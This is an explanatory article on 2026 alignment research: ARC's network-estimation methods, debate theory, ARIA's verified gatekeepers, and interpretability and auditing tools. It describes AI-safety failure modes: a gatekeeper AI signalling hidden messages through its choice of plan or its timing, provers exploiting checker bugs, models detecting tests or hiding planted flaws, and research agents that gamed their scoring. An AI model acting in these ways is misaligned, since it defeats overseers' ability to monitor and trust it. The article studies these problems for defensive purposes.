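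∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> *x* · e<sup>−*x*²/2</sup> / √(2π) d*x* = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

Calculus gives this exactly, because *x* · e<sup>−*x*²/2</sup> is the derivative of −e<sup>−*x*²/2</sup>. Averaging the outputs for 10,000 random inputs would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.006. Reducing that error to 0.0001 would take about 34 million inputs.

The same formula can help with the next layer. Suppose a neuron there adds up 256 of these outputs, each from an independent input, with half weighted by 1/16 and half by −1/16. The positive and negative terms cancel on average, so the sum has a mean of zero. Its standard deviation is about 0.584. A sum of many small independent terms is close to normal, so the second neuron's average output is about 0.584 × 0.399 ≈ 0.233. Treating the sum as exactly normal changes the answer by less than a tenth of a percent.

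In a real network the neurons share inputs, so their outputs are correlated, and small departures from the bell curve can build up. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) handle this with cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from the bell curve. The method tracks them through the network one layer at a time. It can directly calculate how multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants, but it has to approximate the effect of the max(*x*, 0) step. Tracking higher orders takes more computation but makes the estimate more accurate if the network is wide enough.

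Wu and colleagues tested this on multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of layered network, with random weights and 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, the method's error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for the same amount of computation. With four, it was 10 to 100 times smaller, but with eight, the most elaborate version of the method did worse than sampling. They also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, sampling needs more computation than the method by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of neurons per layer.

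The method did especially well on rare events, which matter most for safety. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. With the same computation, plain sampling would usually produce no such event, giving an estimate of zero.

These networks were random, however, and a network that has learned nothing can't be misaligned. Hilton's team had earlier tested methods that use a model's internals, on small language models with one to four layers. The methods did better than plain sampling but worse than more sophisticated sampling. ARC now hopes to understand random networks first and then account for what each step of training adds.

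### What contestants could do with the problem

AI is well suited to estimation problems with a clear score, even when no proof is required. In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve the estimates. AIcrowd gives each entry the weights of several random networks and a limited number of arithmetic operations, then compares its answers with averages from a very large sample. ARC encouraged contestants to use language models, partly to learn how much the models can improve a well-defined score. It also warned that the software that counts operations is easy to cheat, so the score is a much weaker check than Lean's kernel.

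Phase 1, in June and July, used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. A contestant's review, *A technique census of Phase 1*, found that improved sampling beat the published methods that carry cumulants through the network. One contestant measured a 46-fold gain from ARC's third-order method with 4 layers, but only a 1.3-fold gain with 32. Another found that tracking only means and variances gave about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Methods that combined sampling with analysis of the weights looked more promising.

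This was a setback for ARC's existing methods but not for its conjecture, since someone may find a better method. The leading entries had errors roughly 100 times smaller than the best published entries, but their creators published nothing, so it isn't clear whether they had found such a method. The organizers planned to retest the entries on networks contestants hadn't seen.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced $100,000 in prizes, on top of the $50,000 for Phase 1. The networks in Phase 2 had 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error depends on depth divided by width. That ratio fell from 1/8 in Phase 1 to 1/64 in Phase 2, so if they are right, the method should be more accurate on the new networks.

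Researchers might still learn little from a winning program. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* reserve separate prizes for methods that improve understanding, and give less credit for heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque code written by language models. A language model can raise the score by trying thousands of small changes, but ARC needs an idea that will still work on a trained network.

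A prover can help more directly if researchers want a guarantee as well as a good score. In another project, AlphaProof Nexus searched for the step sizes of an optimization algorithm together with a proof of how fast the algorithm converges. It found new step sizes with a better guarantee than earlier work. ARC could pose similar problems, such as finding a rule for which cumulants to keep and proving a bound on the error. Tsoukalas and colleagues caution that their system mostly succeeds in areas where Lean's library is mature, so someone might first have to add the definitions ARC uses.

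### ARC's odds and Matolcsi's objections

Estimating the output of a random network is only the first of five parts of ARC's plan, according to a 2026 overview by an ARC researcher. Most of the five aren't yet problems that anyone could give to a prover. The last column of the table is an editorial judgment.

| Part of the plan | How far ARC has stated it as mathematics | What a prover could do now |
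|---|---|---|
| Estimate a network's behavior from its weights | Precisely, for random networks | Prove error bounds and look for better methods |
| Use the structure that training adds to improve the estimate | ARC has candidate ideas but no nontrivial example that it fully understands | Test proposed definitions on small examples |
| Handle inputs from the real world | As a series of technical questions that ARC has barely started on | Prove results for simple types of data |
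| Define which behavior to reward | ARC needs a function that scores outcomes and hasn't settled on one | Very little |
| Detect when a model gets good results for the wrong reasons (optional) | Nobody has stated a well-defined conjecture | Very little |

If the main parts worked, developers would watch a model's structure form during training, estimate the probability that the model causes a catastrophe, and train it to lower that estimate. They would need to watch training because someone could scramble a finished network so thoroughly that its weights revealed nothing useful.

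Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods fail before then, and he considers ARC's work the most promising backup. Even so, he expects the next few years of that work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover only slightly, for example from 20% to 19.6%. ARC's researchers already rely heavily on AI, and Christiano wants to automate their work as quickly as possible and is recruiting someone to lead that effort.

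David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very skeptical of its larger plan. He doubts that ARC can decide which facts about a model need an explanation. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words occur together in its training data, and nothing inside the model explains this further. But if researchers also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a fact about the data that needs no explanation, they will miss a model that behaves well only while people are testing it.

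He also fears that the search for explanations would focus on the wrong things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. An algorithm that rewards deep explanations might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity before checking whether the model was deceptive.

Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now tries to explain everything that happens in a purely computational setting, and accepts facts without explanation only if they are about outside data. For instance, ARC should be able to calculate how much losing a queen hurts a particular chess program's chances, and do so more accurately than by playing out games. Among facts about outside data, it would prefer simple ones, such as "Obama" following "Barack". The claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as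 the model itself, so Christiano doesn't expect the search for explanations to select it. ARC would also learn a single explanation of the whole model during training, and use extra computation on minor details only when a question required it, so it would no longer have to decide in advance what to explain.

The reply answers much of Matolcsi's objection in principle, but it depends on a method of finding explanations that ARC doesn't have. Christiano thinks explaining a network's behavior is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network. ARC can test this before it has to deal with real-world data, by trying to beat sampling on a network trained in a fully defined setting such as a board game. Christiano thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

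### The mathematics of debate

The theory of debate between two AI systems is closer to ordinary mathematics. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a computation with a trillion steps. One of them states what the computer's memory should contain halfway through. If the other disputes this, they look for the source of their disagreement in the first half, and otherwise they look in the second, halving it again in the same way. After about 40 halvings, one step is left, which the judge can check.

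In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei used the theory of computation to show that if both debaters play perfectly in a debate of this kind, a judge with limited computing power can reach the correct answer to any question in a class called PSPACE. Complexity theorists believe this class is much larger than the class of questions whose answers the judge could check from a short written proof. The result allowed the debaters unlimited computing power, which no real AI has. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved a version in which an honest debater needs only a modest amount of computing power, even against a dishonest debater with far more.

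Provers could check such theorems, look for debate rules that need fewer rounds, or find a strategy that lets a dishonest debater win. But the theorems assume a judge who checks the last step correctly. If the disputed step is whether a test of honesty resembles real use, human judges may make the same mistake every time, and a proof about the debate cannot establish how reliable they are.

### Finding the right statement

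Even in pure mathematics, a prover can solve the wrong problem. The Erdős question about base-3 and base-4 digits originally used the word "density", which has several meanings. AlphaProof Nexus found a proof for one of them, and the team then changed the statement to "lower density" and ran the system again. In another case, the system answered a question from the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, but Green said he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search then found a candidate counterexample to the intended claim, which the system proved correct.

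These mistakes were fairly easy to fix because somebody knew what the question should have been. Gemini had translated the OEIS conjectures into Lean, and Tsoukalas and colleagues partly guarded against translation errors by first having the system prove that each definition gave the correct opening terms of its sequence. Researchers could test a proposed definition of deception in the same way, on small programs that everyone agrees are honest or deceptive. A definition that passed could still fail on a powerful model that deceives in ways unlike any of the examples.

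Provers can nonetheless make it faster to reject bad statements, which is the most useful thing they could do for alignment theory before anyone has the right theorem. A researcher who proposes a definition can ask a prover to prove that it has some desirable property, and also to prove that it doesn't. A counterexample shows what to change, and a suspiciously short proof may mean the definition leaves out the hard part. Researchers could test hundreds of definitions this way, whereas checking each one by hand might take days.

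A theorem's assumptions can also be harder to check than its proof. A prover could quickly verify Bengio and colleagues' short proof about their honest predictor, but developers still wouldn't know whether *C* and *R* are small for a real system.

AI has sometimes helped people find a better question. Quanta Magazine reports that five mathematicians asked Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini to write and improve programs, to find large values of a quantity connected with shuffling cards. When they studied its code, they noticed that it was producing high-dimensional cubes, and they recognized the significance of this structure, which nobody had asked for and experts had overlooked for 50 years.

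Christiano expects AI to help with alignment theory but doesn't want to wait for it. He thinks that if today's methods fail, governments and companies may gain only months or years to find another approach, and that AI's conceptual research may still be "slop" when they need it. So he wants researchers to do as much of the thinking as they can beforehand.

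## Proving that software and AI systems meet a specification

Software engineers can often state the property they want as a theorem for a prover, which alignment researchers mostly cannot do. For example, engineers can specify that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, or never admits a user without a valid key, and a proof then covers every possible input. Some researchers want to extend this kind of assurance to the effects an AI system has on the world. Engineers have had success proving properties of software, but much less with the physical world.

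### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. Bengio and Tegmark are among the paper's 17 authors. The guarantee has three parts, which an AI that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid can illustrate:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. For the grid, it would cover how power flows when the AI starts a generator, and how far demand might depart from the forecast.
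- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It might require the load on every power line to stay below a limit.
- The verifier establishes how reliably the AI meets the specification within the world model. Ideally it supplies a proof, but it may only put an upper limit on the probability of failure.

The world model, the specification and the proof can each range from weak to strong. At the weak end, developers have no explicit world model or specification and test the system informally. At the strong end, the world model provably agrees with the laws of physics, the specification covers everything people might want, and the proof is short enough for a person to read. Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect every system to reach the strong end. An engineer could model a sensor rigorously and the people around it much more loosely.

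Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives a sample specification for an AI controller. In simplified form, it requires that

P(∃*v*: Harmed(*v*, AI acts) ∧ ¬Harmed(*v*, AI does nothing)) < 10<sup>−4</sup>.

This specification requires less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Somebody has to define "harmed" mathematically. Because the comparison is with doing nothing, a grid controller that failed to prevent a blackout would still meet the specification if the same people would have been hurt without the controller.

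A proof about a world model is also only as good as the model. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a controller proved safe for *n* steps is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *ε* is 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. At one step per minute, the guarantee would weaken that much in about 17 hours, so operators might verify a short period at a time.

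### How a gatekeeper would work

Dalrymple joined Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research, to build a "gatekeeper" that would stand between a powerful AI and the world. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals, describes the main steps:

1. Experts write the world model and the specification with help from AI assistants, and people audit the result.
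2. A more powerful AI, sealed off from the outside world, designs a controller and searches for a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A separate program checks the proof. If the check fails, the controller never leaves the sealed system.
4. If the proof is valid, operators can install the controller. They also install a simpler backup, which takes over if events stop matching the world model.

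As with Lean, people need to trust only the checker, which Dalrymple and colleagues say can be a few hundred lines of code.

A valid plan could still carry a hidden message. If the AI could choose among 1,024 acceptable plans, its choice could convey ten bits to an accomplice. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, suggests demanding a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The AI could then only give the right answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A reader pointed out that the time the AI takes to answer could also carry a message, so the gatekeeper would have to control that too.

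### A firewall as a worked example

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple names a verified firewall as his leading idea for a first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires. A firewall at each end of a connection could block every message the rules don't allow. The table shows what a proof about a firewall between a control room and an electrical substation might cover.

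| What engineers specify | What they prove | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved devices can get a message through | No sequence of messages gives an unapproved device an open session | Attackers can't forge digital signatures and haven't stolen a key |
| Every permitted message from an approved device gets through | The program never drops a message that follows the rules | The hardware can handle the traffic |
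| No message makes the firewall read or write outside its own memory | Every memory access stays within bounds, even if the message is malformed | The compiler, operating system and chip behave as documented |
| A device loses access when staff remove it from the approved list | Removal closes the device's sessions, and no later step reopens them | Staff remove the right device in time |

The second requirement is there because a firewall that blocked everything would satisfy the other three.

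To prove the first requirement, engineers can choose a property that should always hold, in this case that every open session belongs to an approved device that has proved its identity. The property holds when the firewall starts, because no sessions are open. The engineers then prove that if it holds before an event, such as a new message or a change to the approved list, it holds afterward. By induction, it holds after any number of events in any order. An AI can write both the code and the proof, while people concentrate on the requirements and assumptions.

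The world model here is small, consisting mainly of a computer and an attacker who can send it any bytes. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a later call for proposals on cybersecurity, argues that this is why defenders can win against purely digital attacks. If engineers can specify everything the software may do and prove that it does nothing else, an attacker has no flaw left to find. But the call excludes phishing, faulty settings, compromised suppliers and physical leaks of information. ARIA estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect software would leave most of that cost.

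A firewall also cannot detect whether a permitted command is harmful. If an attacker tricks an operator into cutting off a city's power, the firewall will forward the command, as its specification requires. To prevent this, engineers would need a specification about electricity rather than messages, and therefore a world model of the grid.

### What engineers have verified

The best-known practical test is HACMS, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran about a decade ago. Engineers put formally verified components into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and specialist teams tried to break in. According to ARIA, the hardened systems withstood intense attacks.

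One of those components was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can reach. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and the real figure would probably be higher because the effort has tended to grow faster than the size of the software. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. The effort required explains why engineers have verified small, critical components and left most other software unverified.

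Dalrymple and colleagues note that hackers have compromised formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In Rowhammer, the best-known attack of this type, a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in the next row. A proof about a program's code doesn't cover this, because it assumes that memory keeps whatever the program stores there. Engineers can extend proofs down to the compiled program and then to the chip, but ARIA warns that many of these layers still lack a precise description to prove things about. Processor manuals, for example, run to hundreds of pages of sometimes ambiguous prose.

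AI could greatly reduce the work of verification. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, for which off-the-shelf language models had to write programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 44% in a verified form of Rust and 27% in Lean. These scores show that general models can already do much of the work, but not that they can verify a complete server, where the parts have to work together, or that the specifications describe what users need.

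ARIA designed its 2026 cybersecurity call to test AI on real components. It offered £20 million for three to six teams to build and verify them, plus an independent team to attack the results. The work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building, one for attacks and one for review. Possible targets include a replacement for the software that administrators use to log in to servers, and a system that limits what a hijacked AI agent can reach. Each team must publish its specifications and proofs, so outsiders can check for anything the proofs leave out. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency will announce the successful teams in the coming months.

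### How ARIA changed course

ARIA originally focused on applications such as electricity grids and drug supply chains rather than cybersecurity. When Dalrymple launched the £59 million program in 2024, he wanted to show that a gatekeeper could run one of these better than existing methods, with a guarantee. He hoped this would persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside gatekeeper systems. The program had three areas: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications.

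The machine-learning team was to take a leading general model and adapt copies of it to four jobs: building world models, reasoning from them, verifying safety and training controllers. ARIA planned to give a single nonprofit £18 million for this work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for that award, barred companies and universities from hosting the work directly. Applicants had to show that they could keep the technology secure and raise at least £3.6 million elsewhere. ARIA had also set aside £1 million to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they prepared proposals.

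Shortly before the October 1, 2025 deadline, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably select nobody. General models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities he wanted would soon arrive "by default". ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and its chief executive agreed. ARIA announced the decision on November 28.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency then cancelled its planned second call for physical systems but let the early projects finish, including one on drug supply chains. Speed was only part of the reason. The plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, so a gatekeeper could offer a much safer way to use it, and that assumption had proved false. Around the same time, Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as director.

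Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, moved the £18 million to verification tools and made cybersecurity the first application. Ammann also judged that a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely, so the program would concentrate on making society harder to attack, whatever AI others built. Physical systems remain a later goal, though the program is due to end in 2027.

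ARIA kept the specialized checker and gave up on building a specialized prover. People can examine a proof checker closely if it is small and does one job, whereas a prover benefits from broad knowledge and creativity. The prover's methods can be as strange as necessary if the checker catches every mistake. Experiments by Tsoukalas and colleagues pointed to the same division of labor in mathematics.

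The decision is limited evidence against narrow provers because ARIA acted on a forecast and never compared its proposed team with a general model. The team's systems would also have been confined general models, adapted from a leading one. ARIA gave up a publicly funded version of something it expected companies to supply anyway. That expectation depends on companies continuing to improve general models. Under a ban like Aguirre's, better provers might not arrive by default, so a dedicated team could be worth funding.

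ARIA's approach also leaves some risk from the prover. A dishonest model can't get a false theorem past a sound checker, but it could exploit a bug in the checker or help write a specification with a gap it can use. ARIA therefore lists the checker as a target for verification. Ammann leaves open how much the program can gain from AI that isn't reliably aligned.

### Objections about the physical world

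Andrew Dickson, whose criticisms Ammann quotes and answers, objects that a proof applies to a model of the world, not to the world itself. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that bugs wouldn't make its software fail, but the guarantee didn't cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the onboard computer. He expects guarantees about physical systems to hold only for rough approximations, over short periods.

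Ammann replies that a model can be imprecise and still support a guarantee, as long as it errs on the safe side. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Ammann also points to Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained entirely in simulation and could beat most people, even though its designers only approximated the contact between the ball and the paddle's soft rubber, using three extra springs. But Ammann acknowledges that this approximation had no proven limit on its error. The robot is therefore evidence that simple models can be useful, but it doesn't show that they can support a guarantee.

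Ammann suggests the monitor and backup controller as a further safeguard. Engineers would only have to prove that the backup could still recover the system if it took over within the next couple of steps, not that the main controller is always safe. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because it can reveal that one of the guarantee's assumptions has failed. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, likes monitoring but goes too far in saying it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. However, relying on the backup adds another assumption, that the monitor will detect such a failure in time for the backup to act.

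Both critics single out a proposal by Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro for machines that provably can't make dangerous DNA. Dickson thinks predicting whether a virus is harmful would take a molecular simulation of an entire human body. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

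Ammann and Omohundro gave different answers. Ammann would have software check each protein in a virus against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject anything that might let the virus in. This would also reject some useful gene therapies and miss toxins, which can do harm without a virus entering a cell. Ammann concedes that the full system is beyond current abilities. Under Omohundro's proposal, a safety board would approve a list of sequences, and engineers would prove that the machine makes nothing else. This is much like the firewall and far more practical than Ammann's proposal, but the proof would not cover biology, so safety would depend on the board's list.

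### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds is not opposed to formal methods. He maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users, and he declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. His main complaint is that the paper's approach to the safety problem has only "moved it around a bit". Instead of showing that an AI is safe, developers have to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather they asked directly what could go wrong and why.

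Ammann answers that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that with this one the assumptions are at least written down where others can inspect them. This helps when experts can recognize a bad assumption, such as the wrong capacity for a power line, but much less when nobody knows the right one, as with how a persuasive AI might influence people. Ammann accepts that the method doesn't suit chatbots and works best where the science is solid. Hatfield-Dodds finds this frustrating because advocates call guarantees essential for powerful AI in general but feasible only in closed, well-understood domains.

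He also argues that neural networks are far too large to verify. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, and a proof that ignored how computers round them could be worthless. Ammann largely agrees, so the gatekeeper checks the AI's proposals rather than the network itself.

Dickson adds that AI is getting better at proofs, but much of the difficulty is in writing the models and specifications. He fears that by the time AI can help enough with those, it may already be too dangerous. Ammann expects AI assistants to help sooner, by suggesting changes to a model or finding cases its authors overlooked. The program's own plans partly support Dickson's view. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that as proofs become easier, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. A much better prover wouldn't remove that work, and could increase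 it by making many more systems possible to verify.

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verified tools could replace general AI in any case. He expects machine learning to outperform explicit software at many tasks, and like Bengio's team he warns that users can easily turn a tool into an agent. Omohundro replies that this is a reason to verify more. He argues that if people can build dangerous agents from small models that run on a phone, governments can't rely on controlling large data centers, so the world's computers and machines have to withstand whatever those agents do.

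In his response to Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A reader thought this unfair, since the paper was less than a year old and ARIA was already funding projects that should serve as tests. ARIA has since dropped its funding call for applying gatekeepers to physical systems. Its cybersecurity teams may show that AI can produce verified software that withstands expert attack, an aim Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports, but their work won't test whether a gatekeeper could safely let an AI run a power grid.

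## Interpretability assistants and automated alignment experiments

Researchers who can't prove what a neural network will do have to study it by experiment. They look inside it for signs of trouble, try to provoke bad behavior, change its training and test the result. Special-purpose assistants now help with the first two tasks. In 2026 Anthropic gave general agents whole experiments to run, including the training.

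### Labeling the parts of a network

When a language model processes text, each of its neurons produces a number, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). To learn what a neuron responds to, a person can collect the passages that activate it most and look for what they have in common, but a large model has far too many neurons to study this way by hand.

In 2023, OpenAI researchers automated the labeling of neurons, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). They showed the general model GPT-4 five passages that strongly activated a neuron and asked it for a label describing the neuron. Then they gave GPT-4 only the label and had it predict, from 0 to 10, how active the neuron would be on each token of new text. They scored each label by the correlation between the predicted and real activations. GPT-4 labeled all 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL,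 but only about 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or higher.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses an easier test. A small general model, GPT-4o-mini, describes a neuron, then uses the description to sort 20 new passages by whether they activate the neuron, as half of them do. For 100 random neurons in a network built to be easier to interpret, its accuracy was 86.6%. This was 43% higher than for a comparable ordinary network, which implies about 61% for the ordinary network, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

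*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in neuron-label scores to how researchers set up the labeling and scoring, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns of shortcuts in the test data. Even an accurate label predicts only when a neuron is active, not what the network uses it for.

### Turning activations into words

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model it will study. The researchers give it activations and a question, such as whether the text that produced them was positive in tone. They used about a million training examples with known answers, including questions about the instructions the other model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after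 a passage. For a model with 70 billion parameters, training took only 90 hours on a single AI chip.

The team tested accuracy on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of 20 models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word from the models' activations 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a test with hidden instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The oracles often guessed wrong, and because nobody had trained them to express uncertainty, they gave an answer even when they had little evidence.

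*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) improved the training, but the resulting oracles still frequently invented details. In its version of the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Asking each question ten times and keeping only answers on which at least eight attempts agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left an answer in only 19.4% of cases. Another problem, which can go unnoticed, is that an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and guess from that text. Bauer and colleagues add that researchers can often learn just as much by reading a model's written reasoning.

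Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, don't need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a cycle that uses two copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it.
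2. The second copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make the reconstruction more accurate.

The score is

1 − (error of the reconstruction) ÷ (error of always guessing the average activation),

where both errors are averages of squared distances. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

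An accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. The descriptions contained false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which further training didn't reduce. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred from one token to the next were more reliable than those that didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they test by other means. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English question in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The team then searched the training data and found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

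Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder test, in which an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without seeing the model's training data. The auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the paper's new tool, which describes a model's activations in text, and less than 3% without it. The tool also takes a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens. Its descriptions also don't estimate how likely a model is to do something catastrophic, which ARC hopes to calculate.

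All these assistants are confined general models, and their breadth seems to help. Karvonen and colleagues compared oracles trained on different mixtures of tasks, and those trained on the most varied mixture did best in ten of twelve comparisons. The strictly narrow alternative is a linear probe, a simple formula that detects one property from a model's activations. When Bauer and colleagues gave their oracles extra training on particular tasks, the oracles never did better than simple probes. So a probe may be enough for researchers who know what they are looking for and have examples of it. But answering a question such as why a model suddenly changed its approach requires a tool that can handle language.

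### Tools that look for bad behavior

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests a model's behavior without examining its internals. A person writes a short instruction describing a situation, such as one in which the model could cover up a mistake. A general model, the auditor, then invents the details and plays everyone the tested model deals with, over many turns. Another general model, the judge, scores the conversation for deception and other problems. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 such instructions with two auditors and three judges, so each tested model received 1,086 sets of scores.

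According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that people would see the tool's results as independent. Petri does one job, but its auditor has to plan and adapt during a conversation, so the auditor is a limited kind of general agent.

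Its main weakness is that models can often tell when they are being tested. More realistic scenarios in version 2.0 reduced the rate at which Claude models showed this awareness by a median of 47.3%, but Anthropic measured it only by what the models wrote. The autoencoders' descriptions can reveal suspicions that a model doesn't express. They suggested that Claude recognized a test on 26% of the problems in a popular programming set, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Researchers can use an interpretability assistant to spot when a good result from an auditing tool may not carry over to ordinary use.

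In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on 56 models with planted flaws, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They had trained the models not to confess. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could question each model and use one extra tool, then submitted ten guesses about its flaw. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the suspect to continue, raised this to 58.0%. With summaries of Petri conversations, the rate was 30.9%, slightly lower than with conversation alone, partly because Petri's standard scenarios concentrated on dramatic opportunities for sabotage. The summaries did help with some flaws, such as excessive deference to users, which the agent detected in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries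 and only 17 without them.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that several tools that produced good evidence on their own didn't help an AI investigator. The investigator sometimes barely used them, sometimes couldn't separate the useful evidence from the noise, and sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. The value of an assistant therefore depends on its user, and experienced people might make better use of the same evidence.

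### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic published its first experiment with research agents in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a model to do better than the weaker model teaching it, a problem people may face when they supervise AI more capable than themselves. They used a small language model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. The student had to learn which of two chatbot replies people preferred, using only the teacher's labels, many of which were wrong.

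They measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 23% of the gap, and one that reaches 79.4% has recovered 97%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in separate, isolated workspaces and shared their findings and code. After five more days, or 800 hours of combined work, they had recovered 97%. This cost about $18,000.

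The agents' advantage over people is smaller than these figures suggest. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on new subjects. The better one recovered 94% of the gap in judging mathematics and 47% in judging code, where it still recovered about twice as much as the best human-tuned method. The other recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at judging code.

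The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls this the agents' most effective method, although Wen and colleagues list it at 78% on the original task. They suspect they adapted it poorly, since they tried only one simple way of reading the large model's preferences. They also say the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with. One failed attempt can't settle which explanation is right, but it shows that a nearly perfect score on small models does not yet amount to a usable method.

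Some agents cheated by exploiting either the scoring system or patterns in the data unrelated to the problem. Wen and colleagues had not anticipated any of these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found others. The team detected and disqualified the entries that relied on such tricks.

### Ten alignment failures

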